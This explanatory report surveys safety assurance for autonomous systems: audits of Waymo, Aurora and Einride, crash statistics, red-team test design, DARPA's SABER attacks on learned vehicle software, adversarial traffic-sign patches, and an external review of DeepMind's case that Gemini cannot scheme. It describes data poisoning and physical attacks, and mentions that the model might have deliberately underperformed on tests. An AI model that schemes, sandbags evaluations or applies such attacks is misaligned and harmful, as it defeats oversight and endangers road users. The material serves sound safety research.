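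An outsider cannot tell how strict this is, because Favarò and colleagues do not include Waymo's targets. They say industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. That is a reasonable argument for waiting to set a common minimum, but it doesn't explain why a company should keep its own targets out of a paper about how it decides.

The criterion is also narrow. If a Waymo drives into a closed lane, no other road user has created the danger, so staff would need to catch the problem under a different criterion, such as rules of the road.

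### Voluntary outside audits

Some developers voluntarily invite outsiders to check their work. In November 2025 Waymo announced audits by TÜV SÜD, which followed an earlier evaluation of Waymo's programme for first responders. In June 2026 Edge Case, a safety firm, announced that it had spent three months reviewing Aurora's safety case. Einride's *Independently assessing the Safety Case for our Autonomous Trucks* describes an audit of its cabless trucks by Research Institutes of Sweden (RISE). Several of the standards come from an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC).

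| Developer and auditor | What the auditor examined | Standard | Did the auditor test driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's safety case programme, by TÜV SÜD | Policy documents, with staff interviews to check that people follow them | AVSC best practice on assessing safety cases; ISO 15026-2 | Waymo describes no driving test |
| Waymo's remote assistance, by TÜV SÜD | Training and working practices, with a site visit of several days | AVSC best practice on remote assistance | Waymo describes a visit to watch operations, but no driving test |
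| Aurora's safety case, by Edge Case | The case and its evidence, which includes data from roads and tests | "Leading industry standards", in Aurora's words, and Edge Case's own process | The announced findings concern the safety case, not a separate driving test |
| Einride's safety case and deployment process, by RISE | Evidence from Einride, along with its organisation and governance | Swedish trial requirements; automotive safety and cybersecurity standards | Einride describes no driving test by RISE |

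All the auditors reached favourable conclusions. TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo's programmes followed the industry guidance, and Edge Case called Aurora's safety case "well-structured" and "actively maintained". In 2024 TÜV SÜD had also found that Aurora's safety management followed another AVSC best practice, according to a Business Wire release.

RISE reached the broadest conclusion, reporting "satisfactory safety" for the design and operational design domain of Einride's vehicles. Its audit was also more directly linked to a public decision, because the Swedish transport regulator's rules for trials shaped the scope and the regulator received the result. Einride acknowledges that its processes need further development to comply fully with the new European rules for approving automated vehicles.

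Uber would probably have failed audits like these before Tempe. But the audits give little assurance about driving, since the auditors mostly worked from the developer's own evidence. The industry also wrote some of the standards through the AVSC, and the companies commissioned the audits, which creates a possible conflict of interest.

### Waymo's crash record and the freeway ban

A developer whose cars have driven enough miles can point to their safety record instead. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers over the same distance in the same cities (0.67 per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77), and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

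If those figures are right, human drivers have about 3.1 more injury crashes per million miles than Waymo's cars. A review that kept the cars from driving 10 million miles would then lead to about 31 more injury crashes, assuming human drivers covered the distance instead. This is probably the best argument against a slow approval process, and supporters of mandatory review need to take it seriously.

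Waymo published the comparison itself, but the analysis uses crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA and lists them so that other researchers can repeat it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

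Neither result shows that the next release will be safe. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, said in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the cars on the road may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Deaths are also still too rare for a firm comparison. At the national average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in only about three over the recorded miles.

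A newer company can't make even this case. Zoox told Axios that it had 3 million miles of real-world driving. Human drivers would average about 0.6 serious crashes over that distance at Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, so a clean record would be weak evidence. A company would need roughly 14 million miles without a serious crash to be 95% confident that its rate was below the benchmark. No company has any driverless miles when it first decides to remove the driver.

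The comparison also uses human benchmarks for surface streets and excludes freeways, where Waymo began carrying passengers in California only in November 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

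Similar incidents had happened on 18 May. Sataua reported that Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, took corrective action and gradually resumed the rides from late July. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the new incidents came after those corrections and the accompanying restrictions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo must therefore have judged its cars ready to return to freeways when they still could not reliably avoid construction closures.

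Waymo replied that the latest incidents had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with officials to resume freeway driving. It also stopped driverless freeway rides elsewhere to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Before the pause, Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

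The reply is consistent with Waymo's good crash record, but a car that enters a closed lane and misses every worker adds nothing to the injury figures, even if it would have hit someone standing a few metres away. Supporters of the current system can point out that California acted within a week and before anyone was hurt, but this was the second time in six months that the cars had exposed construction workers to this danger. Waymo must now show the DMV that its corrections work before its cars can return to California's freeways without a driver.

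## The case for testing by attack, and how such a test is designed

Waymo's crash record comes from roads where almost everyone else is trying not to crash. Advocates of testing by attack accept such a record as evidence about ordinary driving, but object that it provides little evidence about deliberate attacks.

Ordinary driving can miss weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Suppose a vehicle meets each condition with probability *p* and fails in that condition with probability *f*. Its average failure rate is the sum of *p* × *f* over all conditions, and we can estimate that sum from ordinary driving. An attacker looks for a condition with a high *f* and then creates it, which raises its *p*. For example, a stop sign covered in a pattern designed to confuse cameras almost never appears by chance, so its *p* is close to zero. It adds almost nothing to the average even if the vehicle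 misreads it every time, and another hundred million ordinary miles would probably not reveal the weakness.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has built its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) on this argument. On the programme's page, *SABER*, DARPA notes that much work on learned software deals with natural changes in its surroundings. But researchers showed as early as 2014 that someone who controls the input can manipulate the software. DARPA calls the resulting security risks on the battlefield "largely unknown".

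Even a good test programme can miss some attacks. DARPA's solicitation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) gives the example of an intruder who corrupts the stored data that engineers use to retrain a vehicle. The vehicle then drives badly in one kind of environment but still performs well on test ranges, so the engineers have no reason to suspect anything.

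The argument is strongest for weapons and military vehicles, because people will certainly try to defeat them. It is weaker for freight trucks, since cargo thieves who wanted to stop one could block the road with a car instead of studying its software. But all the trucks in a fleet may run the same software, so a trick that works on one will probably work on hundreds, and other people may easily copy a method that took one skilled person months to find. Developers of road vehicles therefore have some reason to commission attacks, though less reason than an army to prioritize them over ordinary testing.

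Laboratory attacks can also exaggerate the danger. DARPA acknowledges that most published demonstrations took place in controlled settings, where researchers had complete control of the input and unrestricted access to the model. It treats the results as an upper limit on what a real attacker could achieve, and doesn't say how close one could come. To find out, testers have to plan an attack as carefully as any other experiment.

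### Designing a red-team evaluation

The planners first choose a specific harm for the red team to try to cause. In an invented example used in the steps below, a company wants to know whether attackers can make its driverless truck stop in a live highway lane at night. A stopped truck could kill somebody, and the result is easy to record because the truck either stops or drives on. An instruction to "hack the truck" would be too vague, since the team could spend its whole budget breaking into the maintenance records.

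The next step is to define the threat model. The attackers in the example are cargo thieves who know the route, have $5,000 and an hour at the roadside, and have never seen the truck's code. If the company were worried about a foreign intelligence service, it would have to allow for attacks that cost millions and for theft of the software. A truck that resists the thieves may still be vulnerable to an intelligence service.

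The planners then set the access level, which need not match what real attackers would know. Thieves might watch the trucks for a year before attacking. A red team with only two weeks can make up some of that time if the company hands over its source code. DARPA went further in an earlier programme, HACMS, by giving its red team a foothold inside an aircraft's computer. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists four access levels. The table gives their usual meanings.

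| Access level | What the attackers have | What a successful attack shows |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Everything, including the code and the internal values of the learned model | The weakness exists, although real attackers would have to obtain the same information |
| Grey-box | Some inside information, such as design documents without the model itself | Somebody with a partial leak or a talkative employee could exploit the weakness |
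| Black-box | The running system, on which they can try inputs and watch what happens | Anyone who can get hold of the product could find the weakness |
| Hidden-box | Neither inside information nor a chance to practise on the system | A stranger could succeed with general knowledge and similar equipment |

Running the same evaluation at several levels of access shows how much the system depends on secrecy. If the red team can stop the truck only when it has the source code, the company has good reason to guard the code, but it also has a weakness that will become urgent if the code leaks.

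Safety rules have to be in place before the attacks begin. In the example, the truck runs on a closed track with no other traffic, and a safety operator has a separate brake that the red team may not touch. Other rules protect people outside the test. According to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (2025), the Pentagon and the US aviation and communications regulators all require approval for tests that interfere with GPS or communications signals. Jamming can affect airliners and nearby towns. These rules are sensible, but they can exclude the most important attack. If the company can't get permission to jam its own truck, the evaluation won't show how the truck responds to jamming.

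The testers also need a baseline, so they plan 40 runs in which nobody attacks the truck. Without these runs, they would blame the attackers for faults that the truck already had.

The red team then tries different attacks, changing them when they fail, as real attackers would. It picks the best one and repeats it in 40 fresh runs, which the testers mix at random with the 40 unattacked runs so that rain or fading light affects both groups alike. The exploratory runs aren't reliable evidence, because a team that tries twenty variants will probably see one do well by luck.

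Suppose the truck stops without good reason in 1 of the 40 unattacked runs and 9 of the 40 attacked ones. The rate of dangerous stops rises from 2.5% to 22.5%. If the attack had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large in the attackers' favour less than 1% of the time. The testers also add up the red team's hours and spending, including those spent on failed ideas, and compare the totals with the time and money available to the thieves in the threat model.

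Finally, the company repairs the truck, and the red team repeats the old attack and then looks for a way around the repair. In *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), DARPA describes a red team's objective as improving security by demonstrating what successful attacks do and what works for the defenders. The defenders learn from the retest whether their repair works. The company should also repeat its ordinary tests, because if its engineers fixed the false stops by making the truck less likely to brake, the truck may now hit a real obstacle.

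### Six phases of military cyber testing

The US military already uses a similar sequence to test its systems against hackers. Nathaniel Bastian, an army officer, manages DARPA's SABER programme. His presentation to companies that might join it, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), takes six phases from the Pentagon's 2020 guidebook on cybersecurity testing and compares them with what the Pentagon had for testing learned software against attacks.

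| Phase of cyber testing | What the testers do | Equivalent for attacks on learned software, according to Bastian |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand the requirements | Work out what the system must withstand | In concept only |
| 2. Characterise the attack surface | List the places where an attacker could get in | In concept only |
| 3. Cooperative vulnerability identification | Look for weaknesses together with the developers | Isolated efforts |
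| 4. Adversarial developmental testing | Attack the system while engineers can still change it fairly cheaply | None |
| 5. Cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment | Examine a system that is close to its final form, with its owners' help | None |
| 6. Adversarial assessment | Act as the enemy while a military unit uses the system for its mission | None |

The phases alternate between helping the developers and attacking their software so that the red team can spend its time on harder weaknesses. The cooperative phase is meant to remove the easy ones first, such as a default password that the developers could have found with a checklist.

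Bastian was presenting a new programme, so he had a reason to emphasise the gaps. But his assessment fits the evidence from Alaska, described below, where the army lacked suitable equipment even for ordinary jamming tests.

### How SABER works

SABER is DARPA's attempt to fill the bottom half of that table. The agency wants a red team that can attack learned software in realistic conditions, along with tools and written methods that other military testers can reuse. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian says people have been "overly focused on the model". A drone also depends on its sensors, data links, retraining data and the landscape it flies over, and an enemy could tamper with any of them.

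The red team can use four kinds of methods. Physical methods change what the sensors see, for example with a printed patch or a decoy. Adversarial-AI methods exploit the way a learned component reacts to particular inputs. Cyber methods break into computers and networks, and electronic warfare blocks or corrupts signals. The team can combine these methods. It might steal a copy of the vehicle's model over a network and use the copy to design a more effective patch. Bastian says no earlier work had joined all four methods in this way.

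Contractors develop the tools. A government team plans the exercises and carries out the attacks, and other researchers already funded by DARPA or the government supply the vehicles. The two exercises last nine months each.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous drone with rotors |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, GPS, lidar and radar | Cameras and thermal imaging |
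| Task | Cross terrain to a set destination | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| What the red team tries to reduce | Average speed | Share of missions completed |
| Programme months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

Each exercise has experiments of about a week in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first month, the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline for the attackers. It starts using the contractors' new tools in the third month. The testers also compare the vehicle's performance under attack with its baseline performance when nobody interferes.

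DARPA gives the red team no advance access, such as passwords, a back door planted in a sensor or the model, so the team has to break in as an enemy would. DARPA does provide general information about the vehicles, and it plans to vary the amount, from white-box to hidden-box, to measure how much difference the information makes. These two rules are hard to reconcile, because white-box access normally includes the model. DARPA may supply the model only in certain trials, but it has not explained this publicly.

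According to DARPA, the experiments will also examine how easy the attacks are to notice. This matters because a person supervises the vehicles and can react when something looks wrong. The supervisor would probably respond quickly if a patch stopped a vehicle on open ground, but might blame difficult terrain if a patch made it move very slowly for an hour.

SABER covers only part of vehicle security. The red team must attack through the parts of the system that rely on learned software. It may alter the sensor data that the software uses to steer, but it may not take control of the steering directly. A vehicle that did well in SABER could still be easy to stop by conventional hacking, so the cyber phases would remain necessary.

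SABER also leaves out the last step of the design above. DARPA will share the red team's findings with the vehicles' developers, but the programme does not cover making the vehicles harder to attack, so it includes no planned retest of a repaired vehicle. If the developers did make repairs between experiments, the later results would reflect both the attackers' and the defenders' progress, and a flat score might mean that both had improved.

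### How SABER scores its attackers

DARPA measures the red team with a single number:

R = 1 / (wP·P + wT·T + wC·C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. If a ground vehicle averages 20 km/h undisturbed and 8 km/h under attack, P is 0.4. T and C are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The weights wP, wT and wC add up to 1 and reflect how much each quantity matters in the exercise. Lower values of P, T and C are better for the attackers, so a higher R means a more effective red team.

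If performance has a weight of 0.5 and time and cost have weights of 0.25 each, then values of 0.4 for P, 0.5 for T and 0.3 for C give a weighted sum of 0.2 + 0.125 + 0.075 = 0.4, and R is 1/0.4 = 2.5. DARPA targets an increase in R over the first month's baseline of 10% in the third month, 20% in the sixth and 40% in the ninth. From a baseline of 2.5, the red team would have to reach 3.5 in the ninth month.

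The team can get there without doing any more damage. The table keeps the same weights and changes the other values.

| Invented result | P | T | C | Weighted sum | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.400 | 2.50 |
| Same damage, but quicker and cheaper | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.275 | 3.64 |
| Same time and cost, but more damage | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.275 | 3.64 |
| No damage, no time and no cost | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 2.00 |
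| Vehicle stops completely, at maximum time and cost | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 2.00 |

The second and third rows both give a 45% increase, which is more than DARPA's final target, but the vehicle averages 8 km/h under attack in the second row and only 3 km/h in the third. The last two rows are extreme cases, but they show a weakness in adding the three quantities together, because doing nothing scores as well as stopping the vehicle completely at great expense.

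A rise in R from cheaper attacks still matters, because more enemies can afford them and use them more often. But an officer who needs to know whether supplies will arrive needs P by itself. DARPA intended the score to show the trade-offs between damage, time and cost, and it can do that only if people can see all three values as well as the total.

The score is also hard to compare across exercises. DARPA will use each exercise's baseline results to decide how to scale time and cost from 0 to 1, and it may use different weights for the ground vehicle and the drone. An R of 3 for both would not mean that they were equally secure.

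Bastian calls 1/R a proxy for operational security risk, but a low value indicates a high risk. This is because 1/R is the weighted sum, which falls when attacks become more damaging, faster or cheaper. His presentation also lists the drone's mission failure rate as the attackers' measure. If testers used that rate as the numerator of the ratio, P would rise as the attacks improved, which would lower the red team's score. The solicitation avoids this problem by defining P as performance with the attack divided by performance without it.

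### SABER's awards so far

At least three companies had won SABER contracts by early December 2026. BAE Systems received one worth $3,888,370 on 1 February, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the official notice. DARPA agreed to reimburse BAE's costs instead of fixing a price because it had little or no past data for estimating the work. Lockheed Martin won $4.7 million later that month, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attack methods and take part in field tests. The competition drew 51 bids, according to HigherGov (2026), a database of government contracts.

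BAE's contract runs until 31 January 2028. If SABER's 24 months began with that contract, the ground-vehicle exercise started in June 2026, and three of its four experiments should have taken place by the end of November. Kitware's later award suggests that the schedule may have slipped. SABER's plan for the attack test is detailed, but DARPA does not appear to have published results from any experiment, so there is no public evidence of how well the vehicles resist attack. DARPA may never publish the results in full, because participants need security clearances and contractors need its approval before publishing anything.

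### Drones under jamming in Alaska

In June 2025, in a smaller trial with public results, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, invited five firms to bring drones and radio prototypes to an army range near Fairbanks, Alaska. For four days, soldiers from the 11th Airborne Division tried to jam them. Most of the firms had never flown their systems outside a laboratory, according to C4ISRNET.

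Two of the firms brought cheap, long-range attack drones. Albon (2025) reported in *Jammed and confused*, for Defense News, that neither drone performed well under jamming. On the second day, the Red Dragon, made by AV (formerly AeroVironment), repeatedly failed to find its target and crashed into a hill. Dragoon's Sender flew past its target, came down and caught fire. By the end of the trial, both drones were striking closer to their targets.

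Jamming may not have caused all the failures. Trent Emeneker, who helped run the trial, said it was too early to diagnose them, because jamming and software bugs can interact in complicated ways. AV had designed the Red Dragon to navigate without satellites, so a loss of GPS alone may not explain why it missed. Some of the firms' equipment was also less mature than the organisers had expected. The companies rightly made baseline flights on the first day, but only repeated flights with and without jamming could show how much of the trouble the jammers caused.

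The attackers had problems too. Much of the division's jamming equipment was more than 20 years old and designed for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. It had less effect than the organisers wanted on modern radios, which can change frequency to escape interference. On the second day the soldiers switched from jamming the drones' control links to jamming their satellite navigation, which suited the old equipment better. A 2021 report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found the same weakness in most of the military's tests, according to C4ISRNET.

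The drones therefore struggled against weaker jamming than they would probably face in a war with a modern army. Even if they had flown perfectly, the trial would have shown only that they could cope with jammers from the Iraq war. Emeneker had wanted to test in Ukraine, where the jamming is real and up to date, but his team could not get approval. Alaska was a compromise, chosen partly because a jammer there would disrupt few people's signals.

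The organisers also wanted to see whether a company could fail one day and return the next with a better solution, which fits the attack, repair and retest into a single week. The division and the Defense Innovation Unit have since held another jamming event at a different Alaskan range, which brought together soldiers, drone makers and companies that make defences against drones (Roth, 2025, *11th Airborne Division Conducts Groundbreaking UAS Experimentation in Alaska*).

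### Published attacks on production cars

For years, researchers have attacked the software that reads traffic signs. Most have worked with academic models, but *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial system. The attack used speed-limit signs altered in ways meant to be hard for people to notice, and it consistently fooled a car's camera system in real driving conditions.

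One successful attack doesn't show how often such attacks would work on other cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, using four production models from four of the best-selling brands in the United States. They presented the work at a security conference in February 2025. The researchers put patches on stop signs and 25 mph signs to try to keep the cars' driver-assistance systems from detecting the signs.

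The team tested the cars as black boxes because car makers keep their software secret. The researchers designed each patch using a publicly available model, then tried it on the cars, hoping that software trained for the same task would make the same mistakes. Before attributing any failure to the cars, they checked that they had reproduced the attacks correctly. Under the original laboratory conditions, their versions of three published attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers.

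On the production cars, 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign, model and vehicle had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. This supports DARPA's suspicion that laboratory results exaggerate what attackers can do in the field. But some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, including one whose inventors had reported less than 20% success against models it was not designed for. The manufacturer of such a car would have missed this if it had relied on the low average.

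Wang and colleagues think much of the difference comes from memory. Once the commercial systems detect a sign, they store its type and position until the car has passed it. A patch meant to hide a stop sign therefore fails if the system detects the sign even once. Earlier researchers missed this because they mostly scored the model's output on separate images. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the results with memory included, the success rates of some attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

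Memory has the opposite effect on an attack that makes a car see a sign where there is none, because one false detection is enough for the system to remember the sign. In a simplified case, suppose the system has ten separate chances to detect a sign, and an attack has a 50% chance of fooling it each time. The attack would hide a real sign only about 0.1% of the time, but it would create a false one about 99.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues tried only to hide signs in their tests on the cars, so their low success rate doesn't mean that attacks creating false signs would also rarely succeed. A false stop sign on a fast road could make an automated car brake hard in front of the traffic behind it. A red team would have to name that harm at the start to be sure of testing for it.

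## Whether outside reviewers find what developers miss

A red team can report only on the harms that somebody thought to test for. A safety case reviewer can also ask whether the developer considered the right harms and whether its tests support its claims. Most of the direct evidence on how often reviewers catch something the developer missed comes from NASA.

Waymo, Aurora and Einride have published their outside auditors' conclusions but little about how the auditors reached them. An unusually detailed account of a safety-case review comes from another field. In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. A reviewer would take much the same steps with a language model as with a truck, though the two are very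 different.

DeepMind argued that its Gemini model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. It said a model would need two abilities to do this: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, meaning a basic understanding of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of them. The conclusion follows if a model does need both abilities and Gemini did lack at least one.

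Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on published documents.

### The steps of a safety-case review

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that they wouldn't influence one another. The team then divided up a more structured analysis.

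| Step | Question | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Define the claimed property | What exactly does the developer say the system cannot do? | DeepMind set no threshold for "severe harm", and its main claim covered more than scheming |
| Model the system | What does the claim cover? | DeepMind did not specify whether it meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards |
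| Model the setting | Who will use the system, and for what? | "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees |
| Trace routes to harm | How could the system cause the harm? | Some routes involved no scheming, because ordinary unreliability could be enough |
| Check the logic and list defeaters | Does each claim follow from those that support it? | Undefined terms, unexplained steps and defeaters that DeepMind had left open |
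| Weigh the evidence | How strongly do the tests support the claims? | Moderate support for narrow claims about the tests, and weak support for claims about real use |
| Build counter-arguments | What is the best argument against relying on this case? | Three arguments, about the tests, human oversight and missing evidence on the organisation |

The reviewers couldn't judge the case without a definition of severe harm. DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe, although it excluded a self-driving car crash because fatal crashes already happen regularly. The reviewers set their own threshold of a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. A reviewer of a driverless truck would have the same difficulty judging whether it was "acceptably safe" if the developer did not share its targets.

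The reviewers also had to decide how much rigour to demand, so they considered severity, exposure and controllability, the three factors that car engineers score under ISO 26262. Severity was high by DeepMind's own account, exposure could be high if all of Google used the model, and nobody could be sure of controllability. They concluded that the case needed very strong evidence.

To check the logic, two reviewers each took one branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work. The team marked the defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) on a diagram of the case. For example, they questioned DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind used this premise to argue that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. It labelled its support for the premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short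 argument from the company's past experience with employees.

Two well-known accidents are counterexamples because neither required anyone to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

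The CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample to the premise as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital's loss is a weaker one because it was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Since both were accidents, DeepMind could narrow the premise to deliberate harm, but it would then need evidence for that version.

### Weighing the evidence

The reviewers asked how likely a test result would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two:

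likelihood ratio = P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false)

Suppose a driverless truck passes a set of tests in artificial fog, and a truck that is safe in fog would pass them 95% of the time. If the fog is thin, an unsafe truck might pass 60% of the time. A safe truck is then only about 1.6 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so a reviewer who was 50% confident that the truck was safe before the tests should be about 61% confident afterwards. If the fog is so dense that an unsafe truck would pass only 5% of the time, a safe truck is 19 times as likely to pass, and the same result should make the reviewer 95% confident.

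Barrett and colleagues judged that DeepMind's test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. They published this judgement in words rather than as ratios because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two reviewers who did this work thought it made them examine the evidence properly, but they did not find the outputs directly useful.

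In the last step, the reviewers combined their doubts into three counter-arguments. The first was that tests of a black-box model's behaviour alone cannot justify such a high-stakes decision. The second was that DeepMind relied on human oversight without describing how it worked. The third was that DeepMind had offered evidence about the product but none about the organisation and processes behind it. TÜV SÜD's audits of Waymo, by contrast, covered the company's processes but not its product.

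### What the DeepMind reviewers could not check

The reviewers had no access to any list of hazards, risk targets or estimate of the remaining risk that DeepMind may have kept internally. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it purely as research. They also could not rule out that the model had deliberately done badly on the tests. DeepMind had released the tests openly, but the reviewers' steps did not include rerunning them.

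This lack of contact made the review slower. Barrett and colleagues write that if they had worked closely with DeepMind, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. Instead they spent time constructing their own account of the system and its hazards. Many of their findings were already among the doubts they wrote down on first reading, and the more experienced reviewers had spotted more of them. A developer in a hurry could therefore learn a lot from a few days of expert reading, though the later work was needed to turn doubts into arguments the developer could answer.

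The review exposed gaps in an argument, but it did not find a fault in Gemini, which may have been as incapable of scheming as DeepMind believed. DeepMind had also identified some of the defeaters itself. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a sensible way to counter a developer's optimism but also makes a critical report more likely. They judged the case by Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield helped to create. Researchers have to compare software that had reviewers with software that did not to find out whether reviewers catch real faults.

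### Two comparisons with opposite results

*Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (Arthur, Groener and colleagues, 1998) compares two groups that worked from the same requirements, only one of which had an independent verification and validation team. NASA's Langley Research Center funded the study, which took place at Virginia Tech. In each phase, the researchers recorded the faults each group found and the time it took to remove them. The group with independent reviewers found its errors earlier and removed them faster. Its software was also substantially more robust in a test of the finished systems.

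James Arthur, who led the study, later reported with Nance in *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (2000) that the reviewed group found errors a full phase earlier and needed half the effort to remove them. They add that both groups had people checking the work but only one had independent checkers, so the experiment comes close to testing independence itself. However, the experiment had only one group of each kind. If the reviewed group simply had better programmers, its results would have looked much the same, and a statistical analysis of the faults can't correct for this because they all came from the same two groups.

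NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory had got much worse results in 1981. It studied software that Computer Sciences Corporation wrote for Goddard Space Flight Center to support satellites from the ground. Jerry Page compared two projects that had independent reviewers with two similar past projects that had none, in *Methodology Evaluation*. The reviewers checked requirements and designs, ran their own system tests and reported every problem, but fixed nothing. They worked for the same contractor as the developers, but in a different part of the company.

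| Measure | What the laboratory hoped for | Result in the two reviewed projects |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements errors, as a share of errors reported from coding to acceptance | 50% lower than in the past projects | 84–90% lower |
| Complex design errors, as a share of design errors | 50% lower | 26% and 23%, compared with 23% and 18% in the past projects |
| Share of errors found only after acceptance testing began | 50% lower | 15.6% and 17.5%, compared with 18.2% and 23.0% |
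| Relative cost of fixing those late errors | 20–25% lower | About the same |
| Share of development cost spent on system and acceptance testing | Below the usual 29% | 26.6% and 31.1% |
| Errors per thousand lines of code in operation | Below the usual 0.5–0.6 | Above the usual rate in both |
| Development cost per thousand lines, without the reviewers | No more than the usual 1.7 staff-months | 2.2 staff-months |

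Page reported that the reviewed projects together cost about 85% more than the past ones and called the experiment "a management headache". The laboratory's published paper, *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, concluded that review had not helped the overall process or improved the product.

That verdict is fair on cost and on quality in operation, but it leaves out the sharp fall in requirements errors. The 85% figure also probably overstates the cost of review, because the two past projects used for comparison took unusually little effort. The reviewers' own work came to 16–18% of the development effort. Adding that to the 2.2 staff-months per thousand lines gives about 2.6, roughly 50% above the laboratory's average. This is still far more than the 15% or so that the laboratory had expected to spend on the reviewers.

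### Eleven years of Space Shuttle reviews

The Space Shuttle's flight software has a much longer record of outside review. In 1988 NASA brought in an independent contractor to review it, and Zelkowitz and Rus (2004), in *Defect evolution in a product line environment*, analysed the contractor's reports up to mid-1999. The developers already had their own checking groups, partly separate from the programmers, so the contractor was looking for what internal review had missed.

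The contractor raised 777 issues in that time. Zelkowitz and Rus set aside the minor ones, such as typing errors and poor programming style, and studied the remaining 164. Of these, 80 led to a proposed change to the software. Another 64 turned out not to be defects and were often raised because the documents were incomplete or unclear. The other 20 led the developer to run or explain a test.

Zelkowitz and Rus classify 66 of the 80 issues they call "serious" as either harmless to both safety and the mission or extremely unlikely to arise. They count 13 possible defects that could have endangered a mission. Five defects of the most severe kind, which could have caused an explosion or loss of control, turned up after the developer had released the software to NASA. For software on a crewed spacecraft, even a few such discoveries could justify a review.

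In the ten releases that the contractor reviewed in full, it raised 24 issues from the top three severity classes before release, while the developer of the main flight software found 886 defects. After release, the contractor raised 27 and the developer found 209. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because some of the contractor's issues were not defects. But the developer clearly found most of the problems, and the contractor contributed a larger share after release than before.

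Nine defects of the highest severity flew on missions in software that NASA released before the reviews began. Only one flew in software released later, and it was in code that never ran. There was no comparison group, so nobody can say how much of this improvement came from the reviews. Zelkowitz and Rus acknowledge that other changes in development may have affected how defects were found. NASA also made many changes to the Shuttle programme after the loss of Challenger in 1986.

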